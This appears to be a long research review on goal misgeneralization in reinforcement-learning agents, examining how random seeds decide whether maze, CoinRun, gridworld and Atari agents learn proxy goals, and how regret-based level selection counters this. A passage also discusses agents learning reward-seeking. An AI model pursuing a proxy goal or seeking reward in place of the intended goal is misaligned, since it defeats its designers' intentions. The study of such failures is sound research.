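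As the agent improved, it cut down every tree in most of its 256 copies of the world, and its reward fell almost to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when six or fewer remained, and both the trees and the reward recovered. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back. They show one randomly chosen run and say that other seeds produced the same phenomenon, but they don't give a number. Any count of seeds that learned the proxy goal would also depend on when it was made, since the same run would count as pursuing the proxy goal at one point and the intended goal later.

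Some large seed counts in these papers refer to tests of an already trained agent, not to training runs. Shah and colleagues, for example, used 100 random seeds per type of partner to test the agent that follows a partner between coloured spheres. They also point out that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in general. However, they expect inductive biases to make one goal much more likely than the other in most cases.

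### Three seeds in Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Atari games, which weren't designed for this kind of experiment, and tested them on modified versions that should be no harder for people. In the original Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to work out where the ball is. In the modified game, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The PPO agents' score fell from 18 to −15, but the IMPALA agents' score fell only from 9 to 6, so agents don't always rely on this shortcut.

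The researchers trained the PPO agents with three seeds and played ten episodes with each. They report an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, in this case the middle 16 of 30. If one seed did well in all ten of its episodes while the other two failed, the average would leave out seven of its ten scores.

Sometimes the result is clear anyway. In Kangaroo, the player can score by punching monkeys or by reaching a baby kangaroo. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and other dangers, the PPO agents' interquartile mean score fell from 13,525 to 0. Scores can't be negative, so at most seven of the 30 episodes earned any points, and none of the three seeds can have reached the baby reliably.

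In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, one seed may have behaved differently from the rest. In one version with stationary cars, the PPO agents had an interquartile mean of 7.56 crossings, with a 95% interval from 0 to 20. If one agent made about 40 crossings in every episode and the other two made none, three of its scores would remain among the middle 16 of the 30 scores. The average would then be 3 × 40 / 16 = 7.5, and resampling the 30 scores would give an interval of roughly 0 to 20. The published figures fit this split very closely, but they would fit equally well if all three agents succeeded in about a third of their episodes. Only the scores for each seed could distinguish the two explanations.

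Even if a split between seeds were confirmed in Freeway, the seeds might differ in skill rather than in goal, because a chicken that never crosses an empty stretch of road isn't obviously pursuing another goal. The same may be true of Kangaroo, although Blüml and colleagues say that agents in that game put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the baby. Studies of this kind still often use few seeds. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster set of Atari games for studying shortcuts, also pools its results over three seeds unless otherwise noted.

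## Colour against shape: hundreds of seeds of one recipe

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, agents can pursue either a place or an object, and they usually pursue the place. A different maze test rules out position as a cue by putting the reward at a random spot. The agent later has to choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape. In follow-up work, researchers trained more than 1,000 agents for this test, far more than in any of the experiments on CoinRun or the gridworlds.

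### A yellow gem or a red line

In the first version, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. The agent almost always went to the star, following colour rather than shape, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 episodes, not counting those where the line stood in the way of the gem.

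With 102 episodes, the agent's true preference could be about 6 points higher or lower than 89%. The figure doesn't show how much other seeds would differ.

Which of the two goals is the proxy also depends on what the designer intended. Every training maze contained a yellow line, so "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing" earned identical rewards. An agent that goes to the gem has learned the wrong goal if the designer wanted it to seek lines, but the right one if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. Ramanauskas and Şimşek take the line to be the intended goal, which makes the proxy fraction the share of capable agents that prefer the gem.

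### Rebuilding the maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the maze because shrinking the picture hid the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. On a 25 × 25 grid, each square shrinks to two or three pixels wide, and any object still visible covers only one to four pixels.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, or picks at random if it can see both or neither. It would see only the gem in 40% of mazes and only the line in 10%, so it would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. Poor visibility therefore favours the gem a lot, but not enough to bring an indifferent agent to 89%.

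The same problem affects training, because an agent that can't see its goal in half the mazes may learn to search in a particular way, such as following the left-hand wall, as well as to head for the line. The original drawings also had smaller flaws. The red line contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the yellow line.

In the rebuilt 5 × 5 maze, every object has one of eight pure colours and stays visible after shrinking. The first agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained there behaved like the original one. It reached the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of levels, which counts as full preference. They then trained six groups of agents, changing only the seed within each group:

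| Object in training | Background | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe the results with words such as "most" and "several" instead of counts. They released the trained models and experiment data, so other researchers could work out exact fractions.

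### One hundred agents and three lines

The first group of 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered them a red line and a yellow gem, most kept their skills and strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but still reached an object quickly. If "several" means between five and ten agents, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the share of seeds with no preference together span about 2% to 18%.

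The results so far agree with the earlier finding that agents follow colour. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the same agents a green line in place of the red one, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. Most agents in both groups kept their skills. For example, the agents trained with seeds 3016 and 3472 were both fully capable, but the first went for the green line and the second for the gem, so two runs of the same recipe had produced agents with different goals.

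With a blue line, all the agents preferred the gem, but some of them lost part of their skill.

Changing the colour of one test object, without any retraining, turned a proxy preference that most seeds shared into one that divided them. This makes it hard to give a single proxy fraction for the recipe, because a red line and a green line are equally good examples of "a line that isn't yellow" but produce very different results. A researcher would probably report consistent behaviour across seeds after testing only with red lines, but seed-dependent behaviour after testing only with green ones.

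### Yellow is red plus green

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that starts from how the network receives a picture. Each picture is given as three colour channels, one each for red, green and blue, and each channel is a 64 × 64 grid of numbers between 0 and 255. Pure yellow has the values 255, 255 and 0, so a yellow line on a black background appears as an identical bright line in the red and green channels and is absent from the blue channel.

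An agent can find the line by using the red channel, the green channel or both, and it will earn the same reward in every training maze whichever it uses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that each network settles on one of these options more or less arbitrarily. The differences appear only in the test, when an object may be visible in one channel and not in the other. The table below shows the possibilities on a black background. Its last column assumes that the agent adds the two channels together.

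| Choice in the test | Agent that uses red | Agent that uses green | Agent that adds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem | Gem is twice as bright |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both | Gem is twice as bright |
| Blue line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects only the gem | Detects only the gem |
| Red line or green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line | Equally bright |

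An agent that uses the green channel can't detect a red line, so it should go to the gem when offered both. The agent may therefore be going to the only object it can detect, even though its behaviour looks like a preference for colour over shape.

When an agent detects both objects, brightness alone doesn't determine which one it goes to. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that the agents that prefer the green line to the yellow gem are those using the green channel. In that channel, the green line looks exactly like the line from training, while the gem is equally bright but has an unfamiliar shape. If they are right, the channel determines which objects these agents can detect, and shape helps them choose between those objects.

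### Taking away the textures

In the first group, many agents preferred the green line to the gem, but most were at best indifferent between the red line and the gem. If half the agents used red and half used green, about as many should have preferred the red line as preferred the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the backgrounds caused the difference. The game has nine background textures with different amounts of red, green and blue, so an object can be easier to pick out in one channel than in another.

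To check this, they replaced the textures with plain black, trained 100 new agents and tested each of them in 14 set-ups. The results for the red and green lines now looked much more alike. The difference also disappeared with a grey background, where every line stands out in all three channels because it is brighter or darker than the grey. However, many more of the agents trained on grey lost some of their skill in the test.

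The background of the maze has nothing to do with the reward, but it can change how many seeds end up on each side of the split. Because Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the background in both training and testing, it's unclear whether the textures affect which channel agents learn to use or only how well agents can detect the objects in the test. Testing the texture-trained agents on black backgrounds would help separate these two effects.

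The clearest evidence that agents differ in the channel they use comes from a test in which the black-background agents chose between a red line and a green line. Both lines have the correct shape and neither has the correct colour, so the test has no intended goal and measures only the channel. The agents split roughly evenly between red and green. Many had no strong preference, which is consistent with their having learned to use both channels.

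Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the colour of the maze walls, or even of the mouse that represents the agent, might explain why only the agents that preferred the red line lost some skill.

An agent with a score near 50% may also be following a rule unrelated to channels. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice was often inexplicable. They try to explain these choices by subtle features of the environment. It would be easy to look for something similar in the maze experiments, because all the agents faced the same 1,000 levels. If the undecided agents tend to choose the red line in the same levels as each other, something about those levels is influencing them.

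### Does the channel predict each agent's choice?

If the account is right, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line should predict its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Agents that use the green channel should avoid the red line in both tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 100 black-background agents. Let $\ell_s$ be how often the agent with seed *s* reaches the green line before the red one, and let $g_s$ be how often it reaches the yellow gem before the red line. The fitted equation and its measure of success are

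$$g_s = a + b\,\ell_s + e_s, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_s)}{\mathrm{Var}(g_s)} = 0.56$$

where $e_s$ is the part of an agent's score that the line fails to predict. The agents' preferences between the two lines therefore account for 56% of the variance in their preferences for the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call this reasonably strong but less robust than they expected.

Chance variation in the tests can't explain much of the remaining 44%, because each agent's score has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

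A better explanation for part of the gap is that the account doesn't predict a straight line. For example, a third of the agents might use only red, a third only green, and a third the sum of both channels. In the test with two lines, these groups would reach the green line first 20%, 80% and 50% of the time, respectively. In the test with the gem, the green-only and both-channel agents would reach the gem first 80% of the time, and the red-only agents, assuming they go for the familiar shape, only 20% of the time. Every agent in this example follows the account, yet the best straight line has an R² of only 0.75. If half of the agents add both channels and the rest divide equally between red and green, R² falls to 0.67. The observed value of 0.56 is therefore closer to what the account predicts than it first appears.

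The regression has a different weakness because the red line appears in both tests. An agent that avoids red lines for some other reason, perhaps because they resemble something it learned to walk around, would score high on both measures. Enough such agents would produce a correlation even if the channels had no effect.

A more direct test would put a red line alone in the maze. On a black background, a red line looks the same as a yellow line with the green channel deleted, so agents that depend on green should behave as if the maze were empty. Researchers would need to compare each agent with its own performance in an empty-looking maze, because some agents find objects quickly without seeing them. When both objects were invisible, some of the black-background agents still reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know how these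 agents do this, but a systematic tour might be enough in such a small maze.

At least one agent, trained with seed 8894, clearly doesn't fit this pattern. It prefers the green line to the red line, which suggests that it uses the green channel. It should then be unable to detect a red line and should go to the yellow gem instead, but it prefers the red line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned both features, with a preference for green but a stronger one for the line shape. If so, this recipe can produce an agent that follows shape, even though most seeds don't.

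### A split with only one channel

The results for agents trained on a red line are harder to reconcile with the account. Pure red appears in only one colour channel, so an agent can detect the line against a black background in only one way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore expected that the seed would make no difference and that goal misgeneralization would disappear.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. The agents split roughly evenly between the two objects, and the researchers say they can't explain this result.

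This experiment is probably the best available evidence that the seed can determine whether an agent follows colour or shape. In the test, the agent chooses between an object with the right shape but the wrong colour and one with the right colour but the wrong shape. Both objects are fully bright in the only channel that mattered in training. Even if "roughly even" covers anything from 40 to 60 agents out of 100, the exact 95% confidence intervals would put the true fraction of seeds that learn the proxy between about 30% and 70%.

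Another result from the same group may offer a clue. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one, some reached the red line first in more than 80% of levels, which is more often than they would have if they had ignored the other line and stepped on it only by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents may have perceived the blue and green lines as walls and so walked around them.

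A yellow line contains green. If some networks had learned to treat green as an obstacle and others had learned to ignore it, the first kind would avoid the yellow line and the second would be drawn to its familiar shape. This would mean that channels an agent doesn't need for finding its goal can affect what it does in the test, because training put little pressure on how it responds to a bright green object. This explanation is speculative, but comparing how strongly each of the 100 agents avoids green lines with how often it chooses the yellow line would be a simple way to check it.

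An even stranger agent in this group, trained with seed 1983, slightly prefers a blue line to a red gem, and goes capably to a blue line when the alternative is a green one. It had earned reward only for reaching red lines, and a blue line is invisible in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek have no explanation for why it seeks out blue lines.

### Looking for rare agents among 512

After noticing unusual dots in many of their plots, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a much larger group of 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so a white line gives the network more ways to solve the same task. They then tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects, which took about 5.6 million episodes in all. They looked for unusual agents using clustering, outlier detection and simple sorting.

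Of the 512 agents trained on white lines, only the one with seed 439 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The gem has the right colour but the wrong shape, while the yellow line has the right shape and lacks only the blue channel.

This is nearly the reverse of the original result, in which agents trained on a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The red line shared one of the training object's two bright colour channels, while the yellow line here shared two of three, so the difference may come from how much of the training colour the line retains. Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more than colour in a different maze, with one seed per agent. Neither "agents follow colour" nor "agents follow shape" seems to hold in general for this kind of network.

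The white-line agents also suggest that few capable seeds rely on blue alone. An agent that used only the blue channel would detect the white gem but not the yellow line, so it should strongly prefer the gem, and only one capable agent did. Only two agents, with seeds 56 and 3824, stood out for failing to prefer the white line to a yellow one, and they seemed to ignore the blue channel altogether. Most of the others apparently used blue to some extent, together with something else.

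Several more agents stood out:

- The agent with seed 2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but strongly preferred purple lines.
- Seeds 1278 and 410 both produced a very strong preference for the blue line. With only a red and a green line to choose from, the first agent lost its skill and the second didn't.
- The agent with seed 2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test. The agent with seed 9986 had no colour preference either, but was much less capable with single-channel colours.
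- The agent with seed 9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, even though each of them was exactly what it had learned to reach.

Most of these oddities concern skill or colour preference and don't count as learning the proxy goal. Two white lines, for instance, offer no choice between goals. Some apparent oddities are probably not real. The agent with seed 6406 seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but all of these preferences were close to 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the cycle to statistical noise.

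The strong preference of the agent with seed 439 can't be noise of that kind, because it was measured too precisely, over 1,000 test levels. It is still very uncertain how often such agents occur. If the true rate is one in 512, a second batch of 512 agents would have a 37% chance of containing none, so failing to find another wouldn't show that the first was a fluke.

### A small maze and a bundled seed

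Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that a 5 × 5 maze may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully. The network needs to find one bright object on a plain background, which it can do without learning much about lines or yellow. In their view, a more complex agent that works from images might show a real preference between colour and shape even if these agents don't. Pure colours also make the channels unusually easy to separate. Objects in photographs rarely appear in only one or two channels, so an arbitrary choice of channel might have much less effect there.

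The experiments can't show which part of the seed matters, because each new seed changed both the initial weights and the training levels. A trained agent finishes a maze in about four steps, so 10 million steps of training probably include over a million attempts. Agents trained with different seeds should therefore encounter a similar variety of mazes overall, which makes the initial weights or the first few thousand episodes a more likely source of the split than an unusual set of levels. A crossed design could test this by training an agent on every combination of ten sets of initial weights and ten sets of levels, which would take 100 runs, as many as one of the original groups. If agents that start from the same weights usually learn the same goal whatever levels they train on, the weights are responsible.

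## How the result changes when some training levels separate the goals

Varying the walls, platforms and starting points in training levels builds skill but doesn't separate the two goals, which is why agents in CoinRun and the cheese maze could train on 100,000 levels and still learn the proxy goal. Researchers have added controlled amounts of distinguishing levels, where pursuing each goal leads to different behavior, to find out how many it takes to change the result.

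### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues did this first in CoinRun, training agents on different mixes of levels, with the coin in a random place in some levels and at the right-hand end in the rest. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. If this experiment used their standard 100,000 training levels, 2% would be about 2,000 levels. They didn't try any share between 0 and 2%, so the smallest share that works could be much lower.

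Langosco and colleagues describe this as a drop in the probability of goal misgeneralization. That probability is how often agents miss the coin and reach the end of a test level, averaged over levels and agents, so it is not a proxy fraction.

The proxy goal was harder to remove in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

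When the training levels place the cheese within a small region at the top right corner of the maze, an agent could do very well by going to that part of the maze and then looking for the cheese. The levels barely separate this strategy from seeking cheese throughout the maze. They do separate cheese-seeking from going to the corner square and staying there. Ignoring walls, the cheese is outside the corner square in 75% of levels with a 2 × 2 region and 96% with a 5 × 5 region, so an agent that stayed in the corner would fail in nearly all of the 5 × 5 levels. A level can therefore separate the intended goal from one proxy but not another, and ruling out one proxy can leave a closely related one that still earns almost full reward.

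### Three gridworlds with a controlled mix

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested much smaller shares. They built three gridworlds based on Langosco and colleagues' games. Each is a 13 × 13 maze in which a square usually has a 25% chance of being a wall. Each also has two level generators, one for levels where the goals coincide and one for levels where they usually come apart:

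- In Cheese in the Corner, a mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The first generator always puts the cheese in the top left corner, and the second puts it anywhere. The proxy goal is to go to the corner.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the first generator puts the cheese and a dish on the same square, and the second places them independently. Touching either one ends the episode, but only the cheese earns a point. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
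- Keys and Chests has the same rules as Langosco and colleagues' game, with 1 point for each chest. The first generator provides 3 keys and 10 chests, and the second provides 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal is to collect keys for their own sake.

Here α is the probability that a training level comes from the second generator:

$$\Lambda_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Lambda_{\text{together}} + \alpha\,\Lambda_{\text{apart}}$$

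where each Λ is a distribution over levels. The true share of distinguishing levels is slightly lower than α. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of levels from the second generator, and the randomly chosen square is occasionally the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1 (0.001% to 10%) and also trained agents with α = 0 and α = 1. They used PPO and a network similar to the one Langosco and colleagues used, and trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. Their baseline method was domain randomization, which draws new levels from the same fixed mix for every update. They measured the average return in 256 levels from the second generator.

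With this ordinary training, agents in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests pursued the proxy goal until α, the share of training levels that separate the goals, reached about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of these three games.

Low return in the test could also mean that agents had lost their skill, so the researchers ran two checks. First, they tested the agents in levels where the goals coincide. The agents still did well there, except for the Keys and Chests agents with α = 1, which had never trained on such levels. Second, they scored the agents on the proxy goal in the distinguishing levels. These scores were high where scores for the intended goal were low, so the mice that missed the cheese were generally reaching the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the researchers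 counted the keys a mouse was carrying, since a mouse can use only three keys when there are three chests.

The threshold also depends on how the agent's observations represent the maze. The network receives a stack of 15 × 15 grids, including one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. In the main Cheese on a Dish experiments, six identical grids marked the dish, which slightly biased the network towards using it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish with only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small values of α. Extra grids made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. The 1% threshold is therefore specific to the whole training setup, including the number of dish grids, even though that number doesn't affect the reward.

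Another experiment in Cheese in the Corner restricted the second generator to putting the cheese within a square region around the corner. Ordinary training led to low test returns for every region size. But the largest region was the whole maze, where ordinary training works if α is high enough, so α was presumably too low in this experiment for the region's size to matter.

### When pursuing the proxy is good enough

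Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so they assume it finds one whose expected return is within ε of the best possible, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. They prove that if α, the proportion of training levels that distinguish the goals, is at most ε, then at least one of these nearly optimal policies pursues the proxy goal.

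The proof is short. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in levels where the goals coincide, and it loses at most 1 in a distinguishing level. If $V(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy on the training mix and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, then

$$V(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) \;\geq\; V(\pi^*) - \alpha \;\geq\; V(\pi^*) - \varepsilon$$

Suppose a cheese-seeking mouse earns 0.9 on average in both kinds of level, because walls block the cheese in some mazes. A corner-seeking mouse also earns 0.9 on average when the cheese is in the corner but, for simplicity, earns nothing when it isn't, so its average return in training is 0.9 × (1 − α). The table shows how small the difference between the two mice's average returns can be. It also shows roughly how many levels from the second generator an agent would encounter in 200 million steps, assuming each of the 256 parallel copies of the game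 gets one new level per update.

| α | Levels from the second generator, per update | Levels from the second generator, per run | Return of the cheese-seeker | Return of the corner-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.003 | 16 | 0.9 | 0.89999 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 1,600 | 0.9 | 0.8991 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 16,000 | 0.9 | 0.891 |
| 10% | 26 | 160,000 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

At α = 1%, the two mice's average returns differ by only 0.009, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible return could produce either mouse. A researcher would have trouble telling them apart from the learning curve, because the average return of a 256-level batch would vary by about 0.02 by chance. But in levels where the cheese is never in the corner, one mouse earns 0.9 and the other earns nothing.

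The theorem shows only that a policy pursuing the proxy can be nearly optimal. Policies that pursue the intended goal are nearly optimal too, and the theorem can't predict what fraction of seeds will learn the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that they are describing what is possible, not modelling inductive bias.

It also doesn't guarantee that agents will learn the intended goal once α is greater than ε. A policy that pursues the proxy and loses an average return of *L* in each distinguishing level is still nearly optimal whenever α*L* ≤ ε. A proxy that loses 0.1 per distinguishing level at α = 10% lowers average training return no more than one that loses all of its return in those levels at α = 1%.

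This may be part of the reason Keys and Chests needed such a large share. Collecting too many keys mostly delays opening the chests, and the discount is so mild that a chest opened at the last of 128 steps is still worth 88% of one opened at the first. Pursuing the proxy loses much reward only if the mouse runs out of time.

Cheese in the Corner probably needs a different explanation, since a mouse that stays in the corner loses as much as one that takes the dish. The mouse may have more to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the target is in a different place each time, so the mouse learns to reach any square and only has to find out which object to follow. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse has nearly always gone to the same corner, so it also has to learn how to reach other squares.

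If the theorem holds in practice, longer training should help by making ε smaller. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in Cheese on a Dish with three seeds. At α = 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the proxy goal after the first 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps weren't enough to do this. The total number of distinguishing levels may matter as well as their share. At α = 0.01%, 1.5 billion steps would include about 1,200 levels from the second generator, fewer than 200 million steps would include at α = 0.1%.

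### Choosing levels by regret

Researchers can also change the mix of levels as the agent learns, instead of training for longer on a fixed mix. One way is to choose levels by regret, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return. A corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when the cheese is somewhere else within reach. An algorithm that keeps training the mouse on its highest-regret levels will therefore concentrate on levels with the cheese away from the corner, until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

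Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this method works however rare distinguishing levels are in the original mix. The proof assumes that an algorithm can find any policy's worst mix of levels, the one with the highest expected regret, and that training finds a policy whose regret on its worst mix is within ε of the lowest possible value. That value is zero, because a perfect policy has no regret on any mix. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε on every mix, including the one it meets after training. The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level, because then even the best policy may have some regret.

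Two existing methods approximate this ideal. Prioritized level replay stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret found so far. It sometimes draws new levels from the original mix and estimates the agent's regret in each, and otherwise trains the agent on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones, but they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

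Both methods usually trained the agent on a much larger share of distinguishing levels than the original mix contained. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method prevented the proxy goal at α = 1%, about a tenth of the share that ordinary training needed, and some worked at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret values performed best and was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%.

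These methods fail if α = 0 and the edits can't create distinguishing levels, because the agent never trains on one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented the proxy goal even at α = 0. But this requires a designer who can provide edits that create distinguishing levels and can correctly reward the intended goal in them.

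Poor estimates of regret are another problem. Calculating exact regret requires the best possible return, which can be computed in a small maze but not in most realistic tasks. The more practical estimate replaces it with the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, a mouse is unlikely to get a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so this substitute can be far too low. The level then seems to offer little room for improvement, and the algorithm passes over it. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than ordinary training.

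Choosing the levels with the lowest returns doesn't solve the problem. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese made up about 80% of the store for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the levels from the first generator. Agents trained this way performed poorly even in ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this because no policy can do better in an impossible maze, so the regret there is zero.

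Regret-based selection might also make the learned goal depend less on the seed, since any agent that starts to pursue the proxy gets more levels that penalize doing so. At the lowest values of α, though, the seed could still matter, because a run would encounter at most a few dozen distinguishing levels, and whether one enters the store early could vary by seed.

### Variety may favour another proxy

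Levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy can make that proxy less successful, but varied training may favor a different one. An AI system trained on many tasks might learn to work out what earns reward in each one, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, based on a toy mathematical model and not an experiment. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

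Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training pipelines and models. The framework describes how common a trait is in a model's behaviour, rather than the share of seeds that end up with the trait. In simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that tended to accompany good answers became more common even though it earned no reward itself, but a trait that never appeared couldn't spread.

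The small game agents are probably not capable of reward-seeking of this kind. But moving the coin still illustrates the difficulty, because it separates "get the coin" from "go right" but not from "get whatever earns reward".

### Split seeds or half-converted agents?

Somewhere near the threshold, the average return in the gridworlds falls between a cheese-seeker's and a corner-seeker's. This could mean that some seeds have learned to seek the cheese and others the corner, or that every agent gets the cheese in some mazes but not others. As with the variance split for preference scores, the average is the same in both cases.

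If every agent had fully learned one goal or the other, we could calculate the proxy fraction *f* from the average return *m*:

$$m = f\,r_{\text{proxy}} + (1-f)\,r_{\text{intended}}, \qquad f = \frac{r_{\text{intended}} - m}{r_{\text{intended}} - r_{\text{proxy}}}$$

If cheese-seekers have a return of 0.9 and corner-seekers 0.1, an average return of 0.5 across seeds would mean that half the seeds had learned the proxy. This calculation is invalid if individual agents seek the cheese in some levels and the corner in others.

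The width of the published standard-error bands can help show whether an intermediate average return hides a split between seeds. If eight seeds split evenly between returns of 0.1 and 0.9, the standard error would be about 0.15. If all eight agents earned close to 0.5, it would be about 0.01, mostly from chance variation in the test levels. A narrow band in the middle of the transition would rule out an even split. A wide band would show that the seeds differ, but not how.

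Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only eight seeds for Cheese in the Corner, and their compute figures suggest they didn't use many more for the other games. Training one seed with every method in all three games takes about 20 GPU hours for a single value of α. If they trained at each power of ten from 0.00001 to 0.1, plus 0 and 1, each seed would take about 142 GPU hours. The main experiments took 1,200 GPU hours, enough for an average of about eight seeds per setting, or fewer if they also used values of α in between. Even if we knew that four of eight seeds had learned the proxy, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true fraction would be 16% to 84%.

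The best evidence for partly converted agents comes from testing agents individually. For each training method and value of α in Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues took the agent from the first of the eight seeds and tested it in 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with higher values of α or more advanced methods generally got the cheese in more positions. Some agents also had blind spots, positions where they failed to get the cheese even though they got it elsewhere.

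A single agent can earn an intermediate return in this game. If every agent switched entirely from one goal to the other, its map of successes would go from nearly empty to nearly full between one value of α and the next. But results from one seed don't show how much the other seven differ from it, and all 122 levels used the same walls. Another seed trained on the same mix might have switched goals completely or not at all.

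A single policy can also be partway between the two goals. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent in a similar maze and found that it went through a phase of heading for the corner region but taking the cheese if it could do so on the way. Several agents in this phase would have a middling average even if the seeds did not differ.

Average return can appear to rise smoothly with α even if individual seeds switch goals abruptly. Each seed could have its own threshold, with one switching to the cheese at 2%, another at 4% and a third at 7%. The average over eight such seeds would climb in small steps, which would look like a gradual slope if the experiment included only a few values of α. Plotting a separate line for each seed would reveal this, and would require no new training if the researchers kept the individual results and used the same seeds at each value of α.

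In the version of Cheese on a Dish where α = 0 and only one grid marks the dish, symmetry implies that mice in the test should reach the cheese first exactly as often as the dish, averaged over many seeds. The cheese and the dish are always on the same square during training, so the network receives two identical grids. Random initial weights don't favour either grid, so for any run that produces a cheese-seeking mouse, an equally likely run with the weights for the two grids swapped produces a dish-seeking mouse.

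That average would be the same if half the mice always sought the cheese and half always sought the dish, a proxy fraction of one half, or if every mouse went to whichever was nearer, a proxy fraction of zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe agents trained with a single dish grid as "somewhat robust" even at small values of α, which would fit either case. If any of these mice consistently preferred the dish, the preference would have to come from the seed, because nothing else in the recipe distinguishes the two objects.

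## Why the seed decides in some set-ups and not in others

In CoinRun, nearly every seed seems to produce an agent that ignores the coin. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a red line, about half the seeds produced agents that later followed shape, and the other half produced agents that followed colour. In both set-ups, the two possible goals earned the same reward during training, so the difference must come from how easily a network learns each goal and how much that varies between runs.

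### Why the proxy often has a head start

Goal misgeneralization requires varied training and an available proxy. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real-world problem requires varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. They think that whether an agent then learns a proxy depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm.

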